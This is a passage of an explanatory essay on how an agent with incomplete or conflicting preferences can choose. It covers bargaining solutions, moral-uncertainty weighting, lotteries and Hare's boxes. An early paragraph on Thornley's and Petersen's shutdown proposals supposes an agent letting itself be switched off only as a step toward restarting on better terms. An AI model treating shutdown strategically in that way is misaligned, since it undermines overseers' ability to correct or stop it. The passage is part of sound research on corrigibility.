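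This limit assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. Comparability isn't transitive in many conflicts. John and David can compare sausage with mushroom and with anchovy, but can't compare mushroom with anchovy, so the limit doesn't apply to the pizza example. It would also stop applying to the student if he could consider an option better than both A and B.

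Wentworth mainly objects that Petersen has moved the trammelling to the beginning instead of preventing it. On his reading, the agent picks one of several permissible plans at the outset and then acts as if it had the complete preferences that fit that plan. For shutdown, Wentworth cares about what the agent does, so the fact that another plan was also permissible doesn't reassure him much. Petersen agrees that permissibility alone doesn't make an agent willing to shut down, and says that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions to achieve this. Petersen thinks the gap helps because it gives the agent no reason to make one permissible result more likely than another.

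A further objection uses the same offers that defeated the veto rule. If an agent holds A and knows that B can lead to A+, DSM requires it to trade A for B, even though it doesn't prefer B. If A is staying switched on and B is being switched off, an agent might let itself be switched off as a step towards restarting on better terms. Petersen replies that once the agent has B, it may keep it or go on to A+, so neither final result is compulsory. That is true, but the objection is to the first step, which is compulsory.

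Wentworth seems right about any single series of choices that the agent foresees in full. Some complete ranking puts whatever permissible result the agent reaches at the top, so an observer who saw only that series could not prove that the agent's preferences had a gap. (The ranking may be odd if the result is C, which no weighting of the commitments makes best.) Petersen is right that the gap can still show in what the agent would do with other options. How far it can show depends on how the agent plans. If the agent makes one plan for its whole life, as in one version of Bewley's theory, no later choice falls outside the plan. If it plans for one conflict at a time, the student who chose England this year may choose his mother the next time the question arises.

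Thornley concedes that even an agent with no need to complete its preferences may have no reason to keep them incomplete. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist a change that would make it choose Y. But if it doesn't rank X against Y, its current preferences give it no reason to resist coming to prefer X and then choosing it. The Caprice Rule and DSM therefore remove one motive for settling a conflict without providing a motive to leave it open. They don't settle the conflict either. When both A+ and B pass the test, an agent following the Caprice Rule chooses arbitrarily or at random, so the student is in the same situation as before any trader appeared.

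## Bargaining and weighting between commitments

The student could let both commitments influence the result in some proportion instead of picking between A+ and B. An agent can do this by taking a weighted sum of the scores, or by looking for the result that two parties with those scores would reach by bargaining.

### What a weighted sum leaves open

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick had taken this step for granted. Harsanyi wrote about a society and its members. For an agent with two commitments, his assumptions are:

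- Each commitment ranks lotteries by the expected value of its own scores, *u*₁ or *u*₂.
- The agent has complete preferences over lotteries and ranks them by the expected value of some function *V*.
- If both commitments are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent.

It follows that *V* = *au*₁ + *bu*₂ + *c* for some fixed numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. The third assumption implies that the value of a lottery depends only on its two expected scores. The second implies that an even chance of A or B, which scores (5, 5), is worth the average of A and B, and that any other mixture is worth the corresponding weighted average. A function of two numbers that averages in this way is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each number. If the agent also prefers whatever is better by one commitment and no worse by the other, *a* and *b* are positive.

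The theorem doesn't determine *a* and *b*. If both are 1, A and B tie at 10. Dividing all of commitment 2's scores by 2.5 doesn't change its ranking of options or lotteries, but B is then worth 4, and A wins by 10 to 4. Raising *b* to 2.5 would restore the tie. Choosing the weights therefore means choosing a rate of exchange between the two scales, and the student doesn't have one.

He doesn't meet the second assumption either, since his preferences are incomplete. He can still learn from the theorem what form his preferences would take if he completed them and respected everything his commitments agree on. Any positive *a* and *b* would meet these conditions.

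Harsanyi thought that facts about people could support comparisons between their satisfactions, so better-informed observers would tend to agree on the weights. This is harder to apply to commitments because, although two people's satisfactions may have similar causes in similar minds, a national cause has no psychology to compare with a mother's.

### Taking the scale from the spread of the scores

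Moral philosophers have a similar problem when they ask how to act under *moral uncertainty*, when one is unsure which moral theory is correct. The standard proposal is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, the sum of the values each theory gives an act, weighted by the probability of that theory. This too requires a common scale. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord suggested creating one by *variance normalisation*, which rescales each theory's values so that their variance across the options is the same for every theory.

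The student's original scores of 10 and 0 have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5 under each commitment. Dividing the second commitment's scores by 2.5 lowers its standard deviation to 2, but normalisation undoes the change. The result no longer depends on the units, but it is a tie. Any method that gives opposed commitments the same spread must produce a tie when there are only two options.

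Adding an option that should be irrelevant can break the tie. Suppose the student may also take A-, a slightly worse posting in England that he would never choose while A is available. The standard deviation falls to 4.50 under commitment 1 and to 4.71 under commitment 2. After normalisation, A scores 2.22 and B scores 2.12, so he goes to England. If the extra option were instead a slightly worse way of staying at home, he would stay.

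*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) illustrates the problem with four applications to a charitable fund. One theory counts the welfare of all sentient animals, the other only that of humans. The totals below assume that the theories are equally probable. They scale each theory by its range instead of its variance, as Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000, so its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1.

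| Application | All animals | Humans only | Total without the rat experiments | Total with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Painful experiments on rats | -50 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

Although nobody would fund the experiments, including them as an option moves the money from disease eradication to cash transfers. They widen the first theory's range from 10 to 70, so its differences between the other three options count for less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that one can avoid this by measuring the spread only among options that no other option beats on every theory. In the student's case, that removes A- and restores the tie.

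One can also object to the aim of equal spread. An agent may care deeply about a parent and only slightly about seeing a film before it closes. Normalisation gives both the same spread, so the agent must supply different weights to restore the difference. If it can do that, it already has some idea of how the two compare.

### Nash's solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash studied two people who can both gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. The parties may agree on a lottery. What each gets if they fail to agree is the *disagreement point*, (*d*₁, *d*₂). Nash imposed four conditions on the result:

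- Efficiency: nothing else available is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get the same score.
- Scale invariance: a change in the unit or zero point of one party's scores makes no real difference to the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen result and the disagreement point remain, the choice stays the same.

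Only one rule meets all four. It selects the result that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

among the results that leave neither party worse off than disagreement would. To see why, choose the units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the result with the largest product is (1, 1). No available pair of scores can add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such a result into (1, 1) would give a product above 1. Now imagine that every pair of non-negative scores with a sum of at most 2 were available. This larger problem is symmetric, so the first two conditions select (1, 1). Removing the extra options doesn't change the choice.

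With the disagreement point at (0, 0), a lottery that gives A probability *p* has the product 10*p* × 10(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.5. Dividing commitment 2's scores by 2.5 divides every product by 2.5, so *p* = 0.5 is still best. The student therefore gets an even lottery between England and home, whatever scale each commitment uses.

A good compromise can replace the lottery. Let E be full-time resistance work close to home, which scores 7 on each commitment. The product of its scores is 49, compared with 25 for the even lottery, so Nash's solution is E. On the original scales, E also has a higher equally weighted sum than A, 14 to 10. But after dividing the second commitment's scores by 2.5, E scores 7 and 2.8, and A has the higher sum, 10 to 9.8.

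Bargaining can also include weights. The *asymmetric* Nash solution raises each gain to a power, *w* for commitment 1 and 1 − *w* for commitment 2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the probabilities of moral theories as these powers. They show that when there are two options and disagreement gives each party its worst available score, the first party's favourite gets probability *w*. A weight of 0.7 for the fight therefore gives A a 70 per cent chance, whatever units the scores are in. This weight has a clearer meaning than a weight in a sum, but a deadlocked agent has no more basis for choosing it.

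Even with equal powers, the result depends on how the agent counts the commitments. If the student lists his mother's company and his mother's safety separately, and both favour staying to the same degree, three equal powers give A only a one-third chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version avoids this if the two entries split the original commitment's weight. To split it, the agent must know that the entries are parts of one commitment rather than two commitments that happen to agree.

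### What disagreement means inside one agent

Suppose that until the student decides, he writes for an underground newspaper, which is worth 4 by commitment 1 and nothing by commitment 2. The scores of A and B stay the same, but the disagreement point is (4, 0), so the product is (10*p* − 4) × 10(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.7. Any lottery with *p* below 0.4 would be worse than the newspaper by commitment 1, so the acceptable values run from 0.4 to 1, and Nash's solution is their midpoint.

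For these two options, the general formula is

*p* = ½ + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/20,

with 0 or 1 as the answer where the formula goes beyond them. A disagreement point of (−10, 0) gives A no chance at all. Between people this makes some sense, since a party who would suffer badly from a breakdown has to accept worse terms. Inside one agent it seems perverse. The more damage the student's hesitation did to France, the less his commitment to France would count.

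Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor and that no obvious fact determines what would happen without agreement. They consider several possible answers, which have different consequences for the student.

| Disagreement point | Scores | Result with A and B | Result if E is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst available score by each commitment | (0, 0) | even lottery | E |
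| Random dictator: each commitment has an equal chance of deciding | (5, 5) | even lottery | E |
| Doing nothing, if that means staying at home | (0, 10) | B | B |

In the last row, any move would be worse according to commitment 2, so bargaining keeps him where he is, as the veto rule does. The first candidate can also make the result depend on irrelevant options again. In the charity example, including the rat experiments when finding the worst scores changes Nash's solution from disease eradication to cash transfers, as happened with the normalised sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest the same remedy, which is to ignore any option that another option beats according to every theory.

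Some conflicts have a real disagreement point. When John and David bargained over a shared pizza, each could refuse the contract and keep his veto. With refusal as the disagreement point, Nash's solution would have David's promise take effect with probability 19/24, instead of the 2/3 that kept the expected amount of anchovy constant. An agent may likewise have good evidence of what it will do if it keeps hesitating. But that evidence is not a reason to let the fallback determine each commitment's share, and a reflective agent can often change its fallback. Commitment 1 does better with a higher *d*₁ and a lower *d*₂, while commitment 2 does better with the reverse, so choosing a disagreement point can reproduce the deadlock.

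### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Critics have questioned Nash's fourth condition more often than the others. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that a party's best attainable score affects what it can reasonably aspire to, even if nobody chooses the option that provides it. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the condition with *monotonicity*. If new options raise the most that one party can get at each level of the other's score, and the other's best attainable score stays the same, the first party must not end up with less.

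Their solution gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain over the disagreement point, and makes that fraction as large as possible. For A and B, with the disagreement point at (0, 0), it also gives an even lottery. The two solutions can differ when there are more options. Let F be work for a Free French network in the student's own region, worth 10 by commitment 1 and 6 by commitment 2.

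| Available options | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and E | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| B and E | (7, 7) | (5.4, 7.7) |
| A, B, E and F | (10, 6) | (7.1, 7.1) |

In the second row, the route to England has closed. Nash's solution is still E, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution becomes a lottery that sometimes keeps the student at home, because the score for the fight can no longer exceed 7. In the third row, F improves what is possible for both commitments, yet Nash's solution lowers commitment 2's score from 7 to 6. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution raises both scores slightly with a lottery between F and B.

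People who bargain may well resent a loss like the one in the third row. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the argument from aspirations has about as much merit for moral theories as for people. For a single agent, though, the second row seems more awkward than the third, because the student who loses access to England learns nothing new about how E compares with staying at home. Neither rule needs a common scale, and both give the same result in the original deadlock.

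### Geometric rationality and the size of the problem

Maximising a weighted product is the same as maximising a weighted average of logarithms. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) groups Nash bargaining with other methods that do this, including Kelly betting, in which a gambler chooses stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so putting a positive weight on each commitment rules out any policy that gives any commitment a value of 0. This is why the method ranks a lottery above both A and B.

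Multiplying utilities also makes the zero point important. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* notes that multiplying them directly amounts to assuming that each party gets 0 without an agreement. If the student adds 4 to all of commitment 1's scores, its ranking of lotteries stays the same, but the best probability for A drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Geometric rationality therefore still requires a disagreement point, which the agent sets by choosing each scale's zero point.

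Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a different objection. Someone torn between a charity for the poor and one for animals may want to divide the money. Nash's solution supports dividing it, even if every pound given to a charity counts equally under the theory that favours it. But the solution ranks giving half to each charity and tossing a coin for the whole sum equally, because both have the same expected scores. Most people who want to split a donation would prefer the split to the coin toss. The product therefore protects only each commitment's expected score, which is probably less protection than someone seeking a compromise wants.

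The answer can also depend on how many decisions the agent considers at once. In another of their examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. She gives equal probability to a utilitarian theory and to common-sense morality.

| Combined choice | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
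|---|---|---|
| Kill one; give to extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die; give to extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one; give to the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die; give to the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she bargains over each decision separately, she tosses a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and her expected score is 0 by each theory. If she bargains over both together, she lets two die and gives to extinction risk, which scores 9 by each theory. The donation matters much more according to the utilitarian theory, and the killing matters much more according to common-sense morality, so she can follow each theory on the decision where its stakes are higher.

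This is a good reason to bargain over several conflicts at once. The student might find that the fight matters most this year and that his mother will matter most when she is older. But no agent can bargain over its whole life in detail, and different ways of dividing up its decisions lead to different acts. If the agent can measure its commitments on a common scale, maximizing a weighted sum leads to the same acts however the decisions are divided, as long as they don't affect one another's value.

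### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) proposed a *parliamentary model* of moral uncertainty, which he developed with Toby Ord and described as a kind of metaphor. Each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what they decide. Under ordinary majority voting, delegates for a theory with 51 per cent of the seats could ignore all the others. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning.

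This rule supplies a disagreement point. If the student's two delegations are the same size and don't reach a deal, each has an even chance of getting its way, so each has an expected score of 5. Both would accept E, which is worth 7 to each, and reject the earlier compromise C, which is worth 4 to each. If they find no compromise better than C, the parliament tosses a coin.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, gives each theory's representative a share of the agent's resources instead of votes. The disagreement point is then what happens when the representatives spend their shares separately. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, show why they should not always spend separately. Suppose a donor should fund a fertility programme according to one theory and contraception according to another. If she divides her money equally between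 the two, the effects cancel out. Funding bed nets against malaria is better than nothing under both theories, so the representatives would do better to agree on that.

In another example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, giraffes and canaries are trapped in different shafts of a flooding mine. Peter Singer's theory gives a giraffe and a canary equal value, while Shelly Kagan's gives a canary a quarter of a giraffe's value. If each theory's representative used half of the available bricks on its preferred shaft, all the animals would die. The following table uses their values for three alternatives.

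| Action | Singer | Kagan | Sum if a giraffe is worth 1 in both theories | Sum if a canary is worth 1 in both theories | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the giraffes | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Protect the canaries | 20 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 100 |
| Block neither shaft, saving some of each | 16 | 8 | 24 | 48 | 128 |

The sum favours the canaries on one common scale and the giraffes on the other. On both scales, the Nash product, measured from the outcome in which all the animals die, favours blocking neither shaft.

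A share of resources is a natural disagreement point when dividing money. It is less useful for the student, who can't be in England and at home at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that proportional division gives no guidance when the options are discrete, as in the choice of whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley. They turn to bargaining partly for that reason.

Even without a compromise option, bargaining can limit the influence of an improbable theory with very high stakes. If an agent gives a 1 per cent probability to a theory on which the suffering of insects matters enormously, a weighted sum can let that theory decide everything. With two options and each theory's worst score as the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives the act ranked highest by that theory a 1 per cent chance, however high the stakes. Other disagreement points can give the theory much more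 influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that at least one form of expected choiceworthiness is better overall than bargaining. The abstract of the 2024 published version of their paper leaves the question open.

All these methods assume that every theory or commitment can score lotteries. An absolute rule such as "never abandon a parent" may not provide such scores, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt know of no way to adapt their model to theories that reject expected utility. In a deadlock, the weights also can't be probabilities that a commitment is correct unless the agent thinks one of the commitments is mistaken, and the student thinks both of his are sound.

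### When the parties have different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem and the examples so far use one set of probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch asked how a machine should act for several people who differ in their beliefs as well as their goals. He proved that an efficient policy generally can't keep fixed weights on their goals. After a series of observations *h*, it must weight the utility of party *i* in proportion to

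*wᵢ* × *Pᵢ*(*h*),

where *wᵢ* is the party's initial weight and *Pᵢ*(*h*) is the probability that its beliefs gave to those observations. The party that predicted better gains influence.

We can apply this to the student by modelling his commitments as subagents with separate beliefs. Suppose he will learn on Friday whether a convoy has reached port, and the news does not affect the scores of A and B. Subagent 1, which represents his commitment to the fight, gives the convoy an 80 per cent chance of arriving. Subagent 2, which represents his commitment to his mother, gives it 20 per cent.

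| Policy | Expected score for subagent 1 | Expected score for subagent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 5 | 5 |
| A if the convoy arrives, B if it doesn't | 8 | 8 |

Each subagent expects to win the bet, so both prefer the second policy. If their initial weights are equal and the convoy arrives, the new weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2, and the student leaves. If it doesn't arrive, the ratio reverses, and he stays.

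An efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. Each expected utility is a sum over possible observations, and each term includes the probability the party gave to those observations. Once the observations have occurred, this probability acts as part of the party's weight, so priority shifts towards parties who thought them more likely. If everyone had the same beliefs, the probability would multiply every weight by the same number and make no difference. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) also discusses this shift in priorities.

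After three correct forecasts like the one about the convoy, subagent 1 would have 64 times the weight of subagent 2, though nothing would have shown that the mother matters less. Subagent 2 would want to break the agreement by then, so the policy has to bind it. For people who disagree, one can defend this as honouring a bet that they accepted, but the defence is much weaker for one agent. Both subagents prefer the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the convoy, and an agent that notices this can combine its evidence into a single probability. If that probability is one half, the bet gives both subagents the same expected scores as the coin.

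### When pooling benefits every member

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when subagents would all gain by acting as one. They model each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what it expects and what it tends to bring about. Its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because neural networks are usually trained to maximise the log probability of their training data.

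A group can combine its members' distributions in two standard ways. *Linear pooling* takes their weighted average, which has the same effect as choosing a member at random and letting it decide. *Logarithmic pooling* multiplies their probabilities, each raised to the power of the member's weight, and rescales them to add up to 1. A member can therefore veto an outcome by giving it probability 0. A member benefits if its expected welfare is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

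With two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't benefit one of two different subagents without harming the other. If subagent *i* gives A probability *xᵢ* and the pool gives it *x*, the subagent's change in welfare is

(*x* − *xᵢ*) ln(*xᵢ*/(1 − *xᵢ*)).

The pooled probability always lies between the two original ones. If both subagents lean towards A, pooling raises the probability of A for one and lowers it for the other, so the first gains and the second loses. If they lean in opposite directions, as in the student's deadlock, both lose. With equal weights, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 pool to 0.5, and each subagent loses about 0.42.

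Linear pooling can't benefit some members without harming others, however many outcomes there are. Averaging different distributions produces one with higher entropy, or more spread, than its members have on average, and the logarithmic measure penalises spread. Lee and colleagues prove that the weighted sum of the members' changes in welfare is negative unless their distributions are identical, so at least one member loses.

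Adding a third outcome makes it possible for every subagent to gain under logarithmic pooling. In one construction, all the subagents consider a default outcome very likely, and each also gives some probability to a private outcome that the others consider very unlikely.

| | Default | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Subagent 1's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | −0.33 |
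| Subagent 2 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | – |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.20 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.051 | 0.051 | −0.56 |

Subagent 2's results are the same by symmetry. The logarithmic pool nearly eliminates both private outcomes, and each subagent gains because it already preferred the default to its own private outcome. Pooling may not help if the default is neither subagent's favourite. For example, if each subagent gave its private outcome 0.6, the default 0.3 and the other's private outcome 0.1, pooling with equal weights would lower both subagents' welfare from −0.90 to −1.33. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, no choice of positive weights benefits every member.

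The gain in the table partly reflects a low starting point. A subagent acting alone in this model brings about its private outcome 10 per cent of the time. By its own measure, it would do better to choose the default every time, which would give it an expected welfare of −0.11, more than it gets from the pool. The result applies better to systems that sample their behaviour from a distribution than to a person who can take the option he prefers.

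Whether everyone gains also depends on how one divides the agent into subagents. Lee and colleagues show that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents. A subagent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses, even though splitting it into those parts leaves the group's behaviour unchanged. An agent that wanted a bargain acceptable to all its parts would first need a reason to count some parts and not others.

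## Settling a conflict by chance

In the original deadlock, both Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gave an even lottery between A and B, provided that disagreement gave both commitments a score of 0. An agent can reach the same lottery without scores by requiring only that both commitments get equal treatment.

Suppose a rule may return probabilities instead of a single option, and that it gives A probability *p* in the student's conflict. If we swap the two commitments, anonymity keeps A's probability at *p*. If we swap the options instead, neutrality gives A the probability that B had, 1 − *p*. Both swaps produce the same profile, so *p* = 1 − *p*, and *p* is ½. The impossibility proof uses the same steps but reaches a contradiction, because there the rule must return a single option. The same reasoning gives each option in the Condorcet cycle a probability of one third. A rule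 that uses these probabilities is not deterministic, so two agents with the same commitments and the same evidence may act differently.

The even lottery is worth 5 by each commitment, while the fixed compromise C is worth 4. Any probability of A between 0.4 and 0.6 also beats C by both commitments. But this advantage exists only before the toss. Afterwards, the outcome is worth 10 by one commitment and 0 by the other. If the student settled ten such conflicts with ten tosses, there would be a 34 per cent chance that the total by one of his commitments would be less than the 40 points from ten compromises. He could avoid that risk by alternating between the commitments and tossing once to decide which comes first.

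### Identical processors on a ring

Computer scientists face a similar problem in *leader election*, where a group of processors must choose one of themselves to coordinate the rest. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identical processors on a ring can't do this deterministically. Suppose they all run the same program, start in the same state and work in step. In every round they receive the same messages, so they move to the same new state and send the same messages. If one declares itself leader, all the others do so in the same round.

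Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh showed in 1981 that processors in a ring can choose a leader by random draws if they know the size of the ring. In outline, each processor draws a number and sends it around the ring. If only one processor has the highest number, it becomes the leader. If several share the highest number, they draw again and the others drop out. When two processors toss coins, each round separates them with probability ½, so the chance that they are still tied after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. No fixed number of rounds guarantees a leader, but the probability that they stay tied forever is 0.

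Engineers can also give the processors serial numbers and make the one with the highest number the leader. This choice depends on labels, but that does no harm because any processor can lead the network. The student cares which of his commitments prevails, so he has more reason than an engineer to want the coin.

### Whether the toss is itself arbitrary

People who defend lotteries usually appeal to fairness. John Broome has argued that when several people have equal claims to something only one can have, a lottery partly satisfies each claim, in a sense, by giving each person an equal chance. The student could say the same of his commitments to France and to his mother. But the analogy is imperfect, because the loser of a fair lottery may accept the result when she sees that the procedure treated her as the winner's equal, while a losing commitment can't accept anything and isn't satisfied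 at all.

The opposing view is that a coin toss disconnects the act from the agent's reasons. Once in England, the student can cite his brother and the occupation as reasons for coming, but he can only cite the coin to explain why he came instead of staying with his mother. In Chang's terms, he has not put himself behind any reason for leaving.

Both sides are partly right, because the student first decides to toss and then gets a result. The decision is not arbitrary, since both commitments support tossing over both endless hesitation and C. The result is arbitrary in the sense defined at the start, because nothing he values or believes supports heads over tails. A lottery therefore keeps the arbitrary element but stops it from favouring either side in advance. That should satisfy an agent worried about hidden favouritism, but it can't satisfy one that wanted a reason to leave *rather than*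 stay. A default or a fixed priority can't provide that reason either, as long as the commitments remain as they are.

### The odds, and tossing again

Equal treatment determines the odds when A and B are the only options, but often does not when there are more. If E, the compromise worth 7 by each commitment, is also available, equal treatment requires only that A and B have equal chances, so E may have any probability from 0 to 1.

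Duplicate options cause a different difficulty. Suppose there are two equally good routes to England. If the student gives every option the same chance, he leaves with probability 2/3. If he instead draws a commitment at random and follows it, he leaves with probability 1/2, however many routes there are. But the odds then depend on how he counts his commitments, as the weights in a bargain did. Drawing a commitment also never selects E, although E ranks above the even lottery by both commitments.

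The coin may be biased as well. John von Neumann's remedy works even if nobody knows the bias. The agent tosses the coin twice, takes A on heads then tails, takes B on tails then heads, and starts again if both tosses match. The two mixed sequences are equally likely as long as the tosses are independent.

Suppose the coin lands on the side for leaving and the student is dismayed. His dismay may show that he preferred to stay all along, in which case he was not in a deadlock and should stay. But he might have been just as dismayed by the other result. In that case, if he tosses again whenever he is dismayed, he will never stop tossing and will act on neither commitment.

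His preferences allow a second toss. Once the coin has selected A, he compares A, at (10, 0), with a new lottery, at (5, 5), and ranks neither above the other. Even the Caprice Rule allows him to plan for one extra toss if the first selects A. This plan gives A a probability of 1/4 and scores 2.5 by commitment 1, which is worse than a single toss, and 7.5 by commitment 2, which is better, so the rule doesn't exclude it. But the plan favours his mother by three to one. If he instead tosses a second time whatever the first result, the odds stay even and he only wastes time. His reason to accept the first result is therefore the same demand for equal treatment that led him to toss.

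*Decision making under indeterminacy* describes two ways for an agent to handle its later choices. It can remain undecided and keep track of what it has done, so that its later acts don't conflict with its earlier ones, or it can make up its mind arbitrarily when it has to act. The student's coin toss is closer to the first, because he cares about his mother as much after the toss as before it.

### Hare's boxes

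An agent that uses lotteries needs a way to judge gambles over outcomes that it doesn't rank. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised a problem about how to do so. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, presents it with two closed boxes, one containing a voucher for a holiday in the Alps and the other a voucher for a holiday at the beach. The chooser doesn't rank the holidays, and adding 20 dollars to either one doesn't change that. A fair coin toss determined which voucher went in which box, and someone then added 20 dollars to the larger box.

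| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Alps + 20 | Beach + 20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Alps |

The chooser can judge the boxes only by their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. Each box offers an even chance of either holiday, and the larger box adds 20 dollars, so on this basis she should take the larger box. She can also compare what the boxes contain in each state of the world. She doesn't rank the Alps with 20 dollars against the beach, which is the comparison if the coin lands heads, or the beach with 20 dollars against the Alps, which is the comparison if it lands tails. She knows that she won't prefer what is in the larger box, so it is hard to see why she must prefer the box.

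Doody shows that no theory that allows unranked outcomes can satisfy all four of these principles:

- Permutation: if two gambles give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent should be indifferent between them. (Doody calls this Neutrality, but it concerns states of the world, not the labels of options.)
- Strict dominance: if one gamble has a preferred outcome in every state, the agent should prefer it.
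- Sensitivity to sweetening: an agent that prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z should prefer X to Z.
- Never worse: if no state gives a gamble a less preferred outcome than its rival, the agent need not prefer the rival.

Permutation implies that the chooser is indifferent between the regular box and the larger box without the added money. Strict dominance implies that she prefers the larger box with the money to the larger box without it. Sensitivity to sweetening then requires her to prefer the larger box with the money to the regular box, but the last principle allows her not to.

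Hare cautiously favours judging by probabilities. Miriam Schoenfield, and Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, defend versions of the last principle.

This dispute matters for coin tosses too. Before he tosses, the student must decide whether heads means leaving or staying. If he accepts permutation, he is indifferent between the two arrangements and can pick either, like the shopper with the soup cans. If he compares them state by state, he compares A with B on heads and B with A on tails, so he doesn't rank the arrangements, just as he didn't rank the options. An agent that wants a coin to end its deadlock therefore has some reason to judge gambles by their probabilities.

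### Doody's second result

Doody thinks that supporters of permutation and supporters of "never worse" each have good grounds to reject the other principle, so his second proof replaces both with two other principles. Under "never worse, likely better", an agent need not prefer gamble B to gamble A if A is never worse than B and has more than an even chance of being better. Under "orthogonal equipoise", an agent who can rank two gambles' outcomes in every state should be indifferent between the gambles if each has the same expected advantage over the other. The proof also uses dominance and transitivity.

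The chooser can now pay $2.50 for the larger box and its $20, or roll a die. If she rolls a 1, she gets the regular box; otherwise she gets the larger box with the full $20. Doody inserts two other gambles between these two options.

| Gamble | Heads, die 1 | Heads, die 2–6 | Tails, die 1 | Tails, die 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the larger box | Alps + 17.50 | Alps + 17.50 | Beach + 17.50 | Beach + 17.50 |
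| Regular box + 17 | Beach + 17 | Beach + 17 | Alps + 17 | Alps + 17 |
| Regular box + 5/6 chance of 20.25 | Beach | Beach + 20.25 | Alps | Alps + 20.25 |
| Let the die decide | Beach | Alps + 20 | Alps | Beach + 20 |

He argues that the chooser must prefer each gamble to the one below it.

1. To compare the first two, imagine a button that moves the Alpine holiday from tails to heads, and another that moves the beach holiday from heads to tails. Each button only changes when she gets a holiday and when she gets nothing extra, so she is indifferent to pressing it. Pressing both turns the regular box's arrangement into the larger box's. The extra 50 cents then makes the first gamble better.
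2. A 5/6 chance of 20.25 dollars is worth about 16.88 dollars to someone who values money in proportion to its amount, so she prefers a sure 17.
3. Similar moves of the holidays and the money show that she would be indifferent between the last two gambles if the prize in the third were 20 dollars, so she prefers it with 20.25.

Transitivity requires her to prefer paying to letting the die decide. But if she lets the die decide, she gets the same holiday and has $2.50 more on any roll from 2 to 6, and on a 1 she gets something she doesn't rank below what she would have bought. Under "Never worse, likely better", she therefore need not prefer to pay.

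Doody thinks the most promising options are to give up either that principle or transitivity. The principle seems the weaker of the two. Both gambles give her an even chance of each holiday, but paying leaves her with 17.50 dollars, while the die gives her only 16.67 on average. The principle is based on how often the die does better, regardless of the 17.50 dollars she forgoes when it shows 1.

### Stochastic dominance

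*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) also defends taking the larger box. *Stochastic dominance* is the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance.

Their opponents point out that a chooser who could see into the boxes would not prefer the larger one, and conclude that she need not prefer it without looking. Francis and Gustafsson reply that an agent can't always copy the attitudes it would have with full information. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. An agent that doesn't know how the coin landed should be indifferent between them, even though it would prefer one if it knew.

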